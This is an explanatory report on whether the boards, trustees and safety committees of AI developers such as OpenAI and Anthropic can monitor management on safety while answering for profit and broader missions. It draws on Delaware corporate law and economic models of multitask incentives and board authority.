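# Can the boards, trustees and appointed overseers of AI developers monitor management on safety when they also answer for other objectives?

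## Who watches management at AI developers, and to whom do they answer?

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI systems and sells access to them. Its managers decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. At most companies, a board of directors monitors the managers, hires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a second body that chooses directors. OpenAI's is a charity called the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is a trust called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Outside auditors and government appointees also do some of the monitoring. In this report, "overseer" means any person or body whose job is to monitor a company's management, including all of these.

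Hardly any overseer is responsible for safety alone. Directors usually also answer for profit and growth, and a charity's directors answer for its mission, which may be much broader than avoiding accidents. An overseer who must weigh safety against such aims has a mixed mandate. Under a safety-only mandate, the overseer may consider only safety and security in the decisions the mandate covers. Because mixed mandates are the norm at AI developers, how well overseers monitor safety depends heavily on their powers, their independence from management, and who can sue them if they neglect their duties.

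### How overseers influence a chief executive

When Anthropic announced its trust, it described the default arrangement in American companies. Stockholders elect and can remove the directors, the directors select and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires everyone else. Most directors serve part-time, though some are also managers at the company. An independent director is not a manager and has no close business or family ties to the company.

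Anthropic's board includes both managers and outside directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. The lead independent director, who organises the outside directors when a manager chairs the board, is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

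Boards hand much of their detailed work to small committees of directors, each of which handles one subject, such as the accounts, executive pay or the choice of new directors. Safety committees are newer. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board and can halt the release of a model.

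Trustees hold property or powers on behalf of someone else, or for a purpose. The LTBT's trustees hold a single special share that lets them elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. They do not run the company, and the chief executive does not report to them.

An overseer can influence a chief executive in four ways. The first is appointing directors, which works slowly because it shapes decisions that come up years later. The second is removing the chief executive, which is faster but blunt, and a chief executive who doubts the directors would do it has less reason to listen to them. The third is approval, which means that a step such as releasing a model can't go ahead until the overseer agrees. The fourth is information, which covers the right to ask questions, see documents and get warning of what management plans. The other three depend heavily on information, because a committee can't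 block a release over a test failure it never heard about.

These powers can also be indirect. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the LTBT no direct power to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The trustees would have to remove the directors they elect, replace them, and rely on the new majority to vote him out. Each step is lawful, but an overseer with formal authority may still lack real authority, meaning effective control over what happens.

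### Four parts of independence

Independence means freedom from the influence of the people an overseer is supposed to watch. It depends on who appoints, removes and pays the overseer, who supplies the overseer's information, and what the mandate allows the overseer to consider. An overseer can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, though it is not the only party that can remove them. The Foundation's position is strong on paper, but most of its directors, including the chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so they have largely appointed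 themselves.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group virtually identical, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, is now a second exception. The Foundation has appointed him to its board and to the SSC, and like Kolter, he attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer.

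Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which gives them some independence from management. But the company picked the first trustees, and later trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the rules as the company's outside lawyers. Trustees serve one-year terms.

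Companies often pay directors in stock, and Anthropic notes that they do so to tie directors' interests to those of stockholders. This makes sense as a remedy for a lazy board, but it helps less when a profitable product puts outsiders at risk, because the directors gain from its sales. The LTBT's trustees are not allowed to hold any financial interest in Anthropic, but the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed in October 2025, plus a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns long-term incentives, but it also means that the charity overseeing the company gets richer as the company grows.

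Directors can also have business ties to the developer they oversee. The OpenAI Foundation recently added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) notes that both firms are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Such a tie doesn't obviously make a director lenient with management, since a large customer might be demanding.

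Overseers mostly get their information from management, which writes the papers that directors read before a meeting. An overseer can reduce that dependence with its own staff or a contractual right to documents. The LTBT has such a right. Morley and colleagues write that its trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or where the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation may have such staff without having announced it, but the SSC's members would need them because they are part-time directors.

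The mandate is the easiest part to overlook. A director may owe nothing to management, take no money from the company and employ a dozen investigators, but if the law requires her to maximise profit, she may still have to approve a release she knows is risky. The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring partly address this problem. According to Not For Private Gain, directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

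Even so, this rule is not a safety-only mandate. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely conclude that an earlier release would benefit humanity. The rule excludes stockholders' financial interests from the decision, but directors must still weigh benefits against risks. As of September, OpenAI had also not said publicly which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security.

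Stock exchanges apply a narrower test of directors' independence. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, a director generally fails if the company employed him in the past three years, if it paid him more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board service, or if a close relative is one of its executives. A director who runs another firm also fails if payments between the two companies exceed 5% of the recipient's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The company's own board must also judge whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

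Those limits are loose for a company of Anthropic's size. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion. Five percent of that is about $1.7 billion, so a director who heads a firm that bought $1 billion of AI services from such a company could still pass the payments test. Fees for board service don't count against a director's independence, and Nasdaq doesn't treat owning the company's stock as a bar to it.

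A director can pass every fixed limit in the stock exchanges' independence test even if she owes her seat to the founders, holds most of her savings in the company's stock, reads only what management sends her and works under a mandate to raise the share price. The exchanges designed the test to catch people on management's payroll, which it does reasonably well, but they didn't design it to assess whether a director would stop a dangerous product.

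A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder elects most of the board. Nasdaq exempts such companies from several requirements, including one for independent directors to choose the board's nominees. Anthropic is a controlled company because the LTBT has the power to elect a majority of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of management, but its power to elect directors has allowed management onto the committee that picks them.

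### The legal duties, and who can enforce them

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a stated beneficiary or purpose. If nobody can enforce a duty in court, complying with it is close to voluntary. Four kinds of duty apply at AI developers, and a different set of people can enforce each one.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note, sums up the traditional view that they must maximise stockholder value. In practice, judges rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A director who wants to spend money on safety can nearly always argue that accidents would hurt the business.

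If directors breach their duty, a stockholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. Stockholders in a Delaware company need no minimum stake to bring one, according to a legal textbook on Open Casebook. Texas, where SpaceX (now the owner of xAI) is incorporated, has since 2025 let listed companies require a stake of up to 3%. At SpaceX's offer valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

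OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a wider set of stated aims. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Section 365 gives directors this mixed mandate without ranking the three interests or specifying how much weight each should get.

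Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard allows nearly any balance. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that decision. Unless the charter provides otherwise, when a director without a conflict fails to balance the interests, Delaware's rules on personal liability do not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty. Companies can also shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, so little sanction remains.

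Under section 365, directors also owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. If a released model harmed people who own no stock, they might sue the company under other laws, but they could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance. Only stockholders can do that, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million worth of shares.

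The second half of that rule lets far more stockholders sue once a company this large goes public. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a group with $2 million of stock qualifies, which is roughly 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. Two percent of the company would be around $22 billion, based on The Tech Portal's estimate that its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at that price. Stockholders may not use this right to demand more safety, since they can equally sue because the board gave profit too little weight.

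OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so the 2% rule applies in full. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft, which holds roughly 27%, each meet the threshold alone. Employees and smaller investors would probably have to pool their shares to reach it.

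The Delaware Code also requires PBC directors to report to stockholders, at least every two years, on how far the company has promoted its public benefit. Under the Code, each company's charter or bylaws determine whether the public can see the report too.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe a duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty on the public's behalf. With narrow exceptions, members of the public cannot sue a charity's directors for straying from the mission, even if they stand to lose a lot. For the OpenAI Foundation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware hold this power. By Not For Private Gain's count, they used it to obtain 20 concessions, including the rule on safety decisions, before letting the restructuring go ahead. Unlike OpenAI's stockholders, the attorneys general don't stand to profit from the company.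 But they have many other responsibilities, and they have to learn about problems inside the company before they can act on them.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim rather than particular beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, can sue a trustee who wastes the money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so its trustees must also balance profit against the public benefit. If they do this badly, only the company they oversee and those stockholders can sue them, and no representative of humanity, whose long-term interest the trust is meant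 to serve, has that right.

### The duty to monitor

The duties described so far apply to decisions that directors make. A separate line of Delaware cases covers directors who make no decision because they never monitored the company.

Directors' legal duty to monitor management starts with *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for letting it happen. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the stockholders would probably lose. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to see that the company has a system for bringing them information about breaches of the law.

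In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a two-part test. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. Either way the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so directors who tried to monitor but did it badly are not liable.

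*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the case most relevant to safety. Blue Bell Creameries made almost only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its plants killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products and halt production. A stockholder used his right to inspect company records and found no board committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no regularly scheduled board discussion of it. According to his complaint, managers had known of positive listeria tests for years while the board heard mainly good news.

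The directors argued that Blue Bell already had to comply with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. A lower court accepted this and dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system to monitor it. General discussions of operations did not meet that requirement.

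Such claims rarely succeed. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and courts still dismiss most of these suits before trial. Those that survive tend to settle. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to monitor aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes, and the directors settled it for $237.5 million, mostly from insurers.

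A court would probably call model safety mission critical for OpenAI or Anthropic, which make little besides AI systems. The argument is harder for Google's parent Alphabet or for Microsoft, where AI is one large business among several. At a PBC, the section 367 threshold would probably not block a suit over a failure to monitor, because it covers suits to enforce the balancing duty, and such a failure breaches the older duty of loyalty. This interpretation rests on the statute's text, and a court might disagree.

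Judges, however, have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law, and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee an ordinary business risk. For years hardly any law governed how AI developers handled dangerous models, so boards had few legal breaches to watch for. This has started to change. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, so directors who ignored warnings of such breaches could be held liable.

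The duty's other limit is that it sets a low standard. It pushes a board to have a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and keep minutes. A committee that receives regular reports, asks a few questions and defers to management every time has very likely met that standard.

### The overseers of six developers

The remaining four developers have no charity or trust over them, and their directors' mandate covers safety mainly as a risk to the company. They differ in who holds the shareholder votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most at SpaceX. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

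Anthropic belongs partly in this group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared Anthropic's five share classes to the share structures used by Zuckerberg and Musk. One class consists of a single share, which gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters through a company called Founder LLC. Those matters include electing the three directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does not choose, so ordinary investors cannot decide any seat on the board.

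| Developer | Overseeing body | Who appoints it | Stated objectives | Who can enforce them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, including the SSC | The Foundation's sitting directors | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | Balance of three interests; the mission alone on safety and security | Stockholders with 2%; the attorneys general, under the restructuring agreements |
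| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Same balance as the company's | The company; groups of large, long-term stockholders |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | The LTBT (four of seven seats); stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC (three seats) | Balance of three interests, including responsible AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less |
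| Google | Board of Alphabet | Stockholders; Page and Brin hold roughly half the votes | Stockholder value | Stockholders, by derivative suit |
| Meta | Board of directors | Stockholders; Zuckerberg holds most votes | Stockholder value | Stockholders, by derivative suit |
| Microsoft | Board of directors | Stockholders, one vote per share | Stockholder value | Stockholders, by derivative suit |
| xAI | Board of SpaceX | Stockholders; Musk holds most votes | Stockholder value | Stockholders, by derivative suit under Texas law |

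## Why would answering for several objectives weaken the monitoring of safety?

Economists and legal scholars describe several ways in which answering for more than one objective could weaken monitoring. Most of their work concerns teachers, contractors, division managers and ordinary company directors, so applying it to AI developers takes some extrapolation. Each argument also depends on assumptions that may not hold at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

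### Effort goes to the results that others can measure

Directors have limited time, so a board that spends three hours on a funding round has less left for safety tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how people divide their effort among tasks when their employer can measure only some of the results. In one of its examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

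In the two-task version of the model, a worker puts some effort into a task that the employer can measure and some into a task that the employer can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured output. The worker weighs this pay against the strain of the work and the risk that bad luck will spoil the measurement. The best reward for the two of them together is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

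B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes a little more work on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement.

If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, so the formula's numerator falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and the best reward for the measured task falls with it. Suppose extra effort is worth twice as much on the unmeasured task as on the measured one, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The numerator is then zero, and the employer should offer no reward for the measured task, even if it can measure that task perfectly.

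Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a starker result for a worker who doesn't mind how he divides his hours, in a job that is worthless unless he does some of the unmeasured task. The employer should pay him only a fixed wage. He will do some work without a bonus and divide it however the employer asks, but if the employer offers any reward for the measured task, he will move all his effort there.

A director who holds stock, like a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, is rewarded for a result that is easy to measure. Anyone can look up a listed company's share price, but the main evidence of good safety oversight is that nothing terrible has happened yet. Suppose careless oversight leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and careful oversight leaves a 0.1% chance. The careless board would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster for a decade, compared with about 99% for the careful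 one, so after ten years without a disaster, stockholders would have little idea which kind of board they had.

The model's conclusion depends on the two tasks competing. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task more strongly also increases work on the unmeasured one. This could sometimes be true of AI, because testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour can also uncover faults that would annoy customers. Directors may also care about things other than money. One who joined a board because she worries about AI might read the safety reports closely whatever happens to her shares.

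### Duties without weights

Even a director who reads everything must decide what to do when safety and profit conflict. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that a company needs a single objective because it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension. He was criticising stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve every group with a stake in the company. Jensen thought managers should pay attention to all these groups but settle conflicts by asking what would most increase the company's long-run value. Without a single score, he argued, there is no clear way to tell good performance from bad.

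Suppose a board can release a model in March or in September. On some agreed scale, March scores 10 for profit and 4 for public safety, while September scores 6 and 9. March is better if a director gives safety less than about 44% of the weight, and September is better if she gives it more. If her mandate doesn't specify a weight, she can defend either date. The only option she can't defend is one that is worse on both counts, such as a rushed release that customers also dislike. Delaware law, which requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance several interests, leaves them about this much freedom.

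Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, applied a similar worry to the people who lead companies. They used "stakeholderism" to mean giving corporate leaders discretion to weigh everyone's interests. A leader's pay and job usually depend on stockholders, so she has little reason to use that discretion to help outsiders at stockholders' expense. But she can use it to excuse poor profits by saying she was protecting the public, or to excuse harm to the public by saying she was protecting the company's ability to do good in future.

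Critics say that no one can enforce a duty owed to everyone. To enforce a duty, a court needs a standard that some decisions would fail, and someone needs both the right and a reason to sue. A duty to balance many interests gives the court very little basis for finding that a decision breached it. Legislatures that create such a duty also tend to leave the right to sue with stockholders, as Delaware's did, because they would hesitate to let everyone affected by a company take its directors to court.

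Bebchuk and Tallarita added that stakeholderism raises false hopes that corporate leaders will voluntarily protect outsiders, and so delays laws that would protect them. The same could happen with AI if legislators treated a company's public-benefit charter as a substitute for regulation. Whether they would is a political question that the argument about directors' incentives doesn't settle.

Jensen held that society does best when companies maximise their value, but only if there are no monopolies, every good has a price, and there are no externalities, which are costs or benefits to outsiders that prices don't reflect. An AI accident that harms people who never bought the product is an externality, so his argument doesn't show that profit should be the single objective. His point that an overseer needs to know how much of one aim to give up for another still holds. A mandate could specify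 this with stated weights, or with a rule that one aim takes priority, and still include several aims.

Having a single objective does not make directors accountable on its own, since courts also defer to the directors of ordinary companies. But stockholders in an ordinary company can at least see the share price and vote directors out, while people who might be harmed by an AI model can do neither.

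### Which losses the overseer counts

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the weights. A developer has a model ready for release. Delaying it for more tests would cost the company $0.5 billion but prevent a $100 billion harm that would otherwise occur with probability p. If the harm occurred, the company would bear only 5% of it, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and many victims would never manage to sue.

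An overseer who compares expected losses should delay when p is greater than the cost of delay divided by the harm she counts.

| What the overseer counts | Expected loss from releasing now | When she delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost of delay and all the harm | p × $100 billion | p above 0.5% |
| The cost of delay and the company's 5% of the harm | p × $5 billion | p above 10% |
| The harm, but not the cost of delay | Any chance of harm is too much | Always |

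Suppose p is 5%. An overseer who counts only the company's losses compares a delay costing $0.5 billion with an expected loss of $0.25 billion, and approves the release. She has done the sum correctly and isn't corrupt, but she has left out the expected harm to everyone else, which is $4.75 billion.

The overseer who always delays makes the opposite mistake. If p were one in ten thousand, she would spend $500 million of the company's money to prevent an expected harm of $10 million. Both of these overseers have simpler mandates than the one in the first row, who weighs commercial costs against public harm and makes the best decision of the three. So the problem is leaving out losses, rather than having a second objective in itself, and a mandate with a single objective can leave them out just as easily.

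A delay may also have a cost for outsiders. If customers would lose $4.5 billion of benefits while they waited, the full cost of delay would be $5 billion, and the first overseer should delay only when p is above 5%. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions still allows these wider benefits to count. That is reasonable if the benefits are real, though the estimates will usually come from the managers who want to release the model.

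The other complication is that rivals might soon release an equally dangerous model, in which case waiting might prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. With the original $0.5 billion cost of delay, that would also raise the first overseer's threshold to 5%. Managers can make this argument about almost any release, so an overseer needs a way to check it.

The losses an overseer counts also affect whether she investigates. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, and an inquiry would reveal which. Without the inquiry, the overseer who counts all the harm would delay, at a cost of $0.5 billion. With it, she would release the model if p is 0.1% and delay if it is 3%, which lowers her expected loss to $0.3 billion. The inquiry is therefore worth $0.2 billion to her. The overseer who counts only the company's losses would release the model in both cases, so the inquiry is worth nothing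 to her.

### Formal and real authority

An overseer who knows little often approves whatever managers propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem, and its first example is a board overseeing management. In the model, a manager recommends a project to a board that has the right to overrule him. The board and the manager each work to find out which projects are good, and each succeeds only some of the time.

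If the board finds out, it picks the project it likes best. If only the manager finds out, he recommends his own favourite and the board accepts it, because choosing a different project blindly would probably be worse. The board has kept its formal authority, but the manager has the real authority. How hard the board works to inform itself depends on this condition:

(1 − c × e) × B = g′(E)

E is the probability that the board becomes informed, and e is the probability that the manager does. B is the value to the board of its favourite project, and c is the share of that value the board can expect from the manager's favourite. On the right, g′(E) is the cost to the board of a slightly better chance of being informed, which rises as E does. The board therefore investigates less when it has less at stake, when its aims are closer to the manager's, or when the manager is more likely to be informed.

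A board that watches many subjects also investigates each one less. Aghion and Tirole studied a boss with several subordinates, but the same reasoning applies to a board with several subjects. Suppose that investigating a little more gets harder in proportion to how much the board already investigates, and that managers don't change their behaviour. A board watching four subjects is then a quarter as likely to be informed about each as it would be if it watched only one. Boards can reduce this problem by hiring staff, which makes the OpenAI Foundation's apparent lack of dedicated oversight staff more worrying.

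Urgency weakens monitoring further. In another version of the model, a product has a limited time on the market before something better replaces it, and the board uses up some of that time by investigating. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the board should stop investigating and approve it. AI models go out of date quickly, so a board that cares about sales has a good reason to keep its inquiries short. Aghion and Tirole also noted that directors who don't get involved until the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it. A manager with a project the board would dislike might therefore submit it late, although a late proposal could make the board suspicious.

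Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in boards that interfere less, because managers who expect to get their way work harder to find good projects. But their model was not designed with disasters in mind, and in its basic version the board always gets at least some benefit from the manager's favourite project. If that project might be a dangerous AI model, an uninformed board may do better to refuse it. A board that counts only the company's losses is more likely to approve it without checking.

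Even an uninformed board can use its veto to obtain information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole considered a case where some projects would harm the board and the manager can prove which ones. The board can then refuse to approve anything until the manager has ruled out the harmful projects. A safety committee could likewise refuse to approve a release without test results it can verify. This works only for claims that can be checked, which excludes many claims about how an AI system will behave in the wider world.

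Dividing authority among several overseers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, could strengthen or weaken the monitoring of safety. Overseers who want the same thing may each leave the investigating to the others. If their aims differ and they decide together, a manager may be able to play them off against each other. Giving each overseer a veto makes it more likely that one of them will block a bad project, and may give each more reason to investigate.

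### How success weakens a board

The overseers' independence has been treated as fixed so far, but a successful chief executive can change it. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of new directors as a negotiation between the chief executive and the existing board. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able she seems compared with her potential replacements. The model assumes that chief executives prefer less monitoring and try to get it by influencing who joins the board (*CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, 2017).

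A new chief executive hasn't proved herself, so the directors have reason to watch her closely in case they need to replace her. If the company then does well, they become more confident in her. They would lose more if she left, and they expect to learn less from monitoring her. When a board seat becomes vacant, she can push for someone friendlier, and the directors have less reason to resist. After a few such appointments, the board is weaker, even though every director acted sensibly.

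In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive has only one kind of ability, but the head of an AI developer might be brilliant at raising money and poor at managing risk. Directors with a mixed mandate will count revenue growth as a reason to keep him. He can then use that bargaining power to get a board that monitors him less on everything, including safety. Directors who answered only for safety would have less reason to agree to weaker monitoring, since growth alone wouldn't convince them that he was hard to replace.

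In the model, the chief executive has some say in choosing directors, but how much varies among AI developers. At Anthropic, the company's right to be consulted about new trustees gives managers some indirect influence over the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. A chief executive who holds most of the votes doesn't need to bargain.

### The case against a safety-only mandate

One response to all these problems would be to assign the monitoring of safety to overseers who may consider nothing else. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, give a reason to hesitate. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors what he knows, he gets better advice, but they also become better at catching him when he does something they dislike. He risks more by being open with a stricter board, so he may tell it less,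 and stockholders can end up better off with a friendlier board that knows more.

A safety-only overseer could be in an especially weak position here. She can advise managers on safety but not on sales or hiring, so they get less in return for being frank with her. Aghion and Tirole reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, a subordinate helps his boss become informed only if he expects to gain more from her choice than from getting his own way. For example, he keeps quiet if her choice would give him 30% of the value of his favourite project and he has a 60% chance of finding that project himself. Managers would likewise gain little from the choices of an overseer who cares nothing for their aims, so they would have little reason to inform her.

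In these models, managers can choose how much to tell the board. Laws and contracts can limit that freedom, and the LTBT has a contractual right to request information. But such a right works best when the overseer knows what to ask for. A manager who trusts the board might mention that an engineer is worried about something that hasn't shown up in any test, but it would be hard to write a contract that obliges him to pass on every such worry.

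The other objection is that an overseer who ignores costs would object to every release in the delay example, because every release carries some risk. Nobody could then tell from her objections which models are dangerous, and managers would learn to treat her objections as a formality. If she has a veto and uses it repeatedly, investors and employees have a strong reason to remove her or move the work elsewhere. Overseers need to be able to keep their positions after they make a decision, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when they removed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

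A safety-only mandate could avoid producing such an extreme overseer by setting a maximum acceptable risk and allowing any release below it. In the delay example, a limit of 0.5% would lead to the same decisions as counting everything. But whoever wrote the mandate would have to choose the limit, and it's hard to choose a sensible one without considering the drawbacks of delay. They would then be weighing safety against other aims as they wrote the mandate, before anyone had a product waiting for release.

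### The case for a narrow job

The second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) argues for giving officials in government agencies focused missions. These officials rarely earn bonuses and work hard partly to build a reputation. Observers judge an official's talent by her results. In the paper's model, giving her more tasks can reduce the total amount of work she does.

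Suppose the same talent affects every task an official does, and luck matters as much as talent in each result. If she has one task, a surprise in the result changes observers' estimate of her talent by half the size of the surprise. If she has four, observers also have the other three results to judge her by, so a surprise in any one changes their estimate by only a fifth of its size. An extra hour of work then does less for her reputation, so she has less reason to put it in.

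For the same reason, a flat salary might not keep an overseer's attention on safety. Suppose she has one commercial task, in which luck and talent matter equally, and one safety task, in which luck varies twenty times as much. A surprise in the commercial results would then affect her reputation about twenty times as much as an equal surprise in the safety results, so she would have good reason to neglect safety even if she owned no stock. Taking away the commercial task would roughly double the effect of safety results on her reputation. The effect would still be small, but she would have no other task competing for her attention.

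Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design supports the same conclusion. They studied an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers, and found that the employer should make just one worker responsible for each task. If one worker has less to do than the other, he should get the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the other worker strongly for measurable results without tempting anyone to neglect the tasks that are hard to measure. At an AI developer, this would mean paying managers for growth while separate overseers on flat pay looked after safety.

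But the employer in that model can divide up the tasks however it likes. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that this may be impossible in a factory, where the same worker can always trade care for speed. Releasing an AI model raises a similar difficulty, because choosing the date is both a commercial and a safety decision. It's easier to separate assessing how dangerous the AI model is from deciding whether to release it, and a specialist could do just the assessment.

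The arguments for friendly boards and for focused missions are therefore compatible. A narrow mandate may make an overseer work harder but also make managers tell her less. Which effect matters more depends largely on how much she can find out without the managers' goodwill. If she has her own staff, access to the systems and a right to see test results, the case for a narrow mandate is fairly strong. If she relies on a presentation from management every few months, she may be better off as a director managers also want to talk to about other things.

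### Which predictions can be checked

The multitask model predicts that directors with more stock will spend less time on safety, at least where safety and commercial work compete. Board agendas and minutes would show how directors divide their time, but companies rarely publish them. These records could be compared before and after a stock-market listing, which suddenly makes commercial performance much easier to see. If the model is right, the share of board time spent on safety should fall after the listing unless the company has changed something else to protect it.

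Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggested asking people in the organisation, looking at whose interests decisions serve, finding out whom others try to win over, and counting how often the boss overrules subordinates. They warned that this count can mislead, because subordinates don't propose things they expect the boss to reject. A committee that has never blocked a release might be powerless, or managers might fear it enough to fix problems before asking. To tell which is true, an investigator would need to know which plans managers changed or dropped before the committee saw them.

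Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that boards become less independent as a chief executive succeeds. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, found this pattern in data from 1920 to 2011, though the effect of a chief executive's time in the job was small. For AI developers, one could compare the business and personal ties of directors who joined before and after a period of fast growth, but with only a few companies and a few dozen directors, the evidence would be weak.

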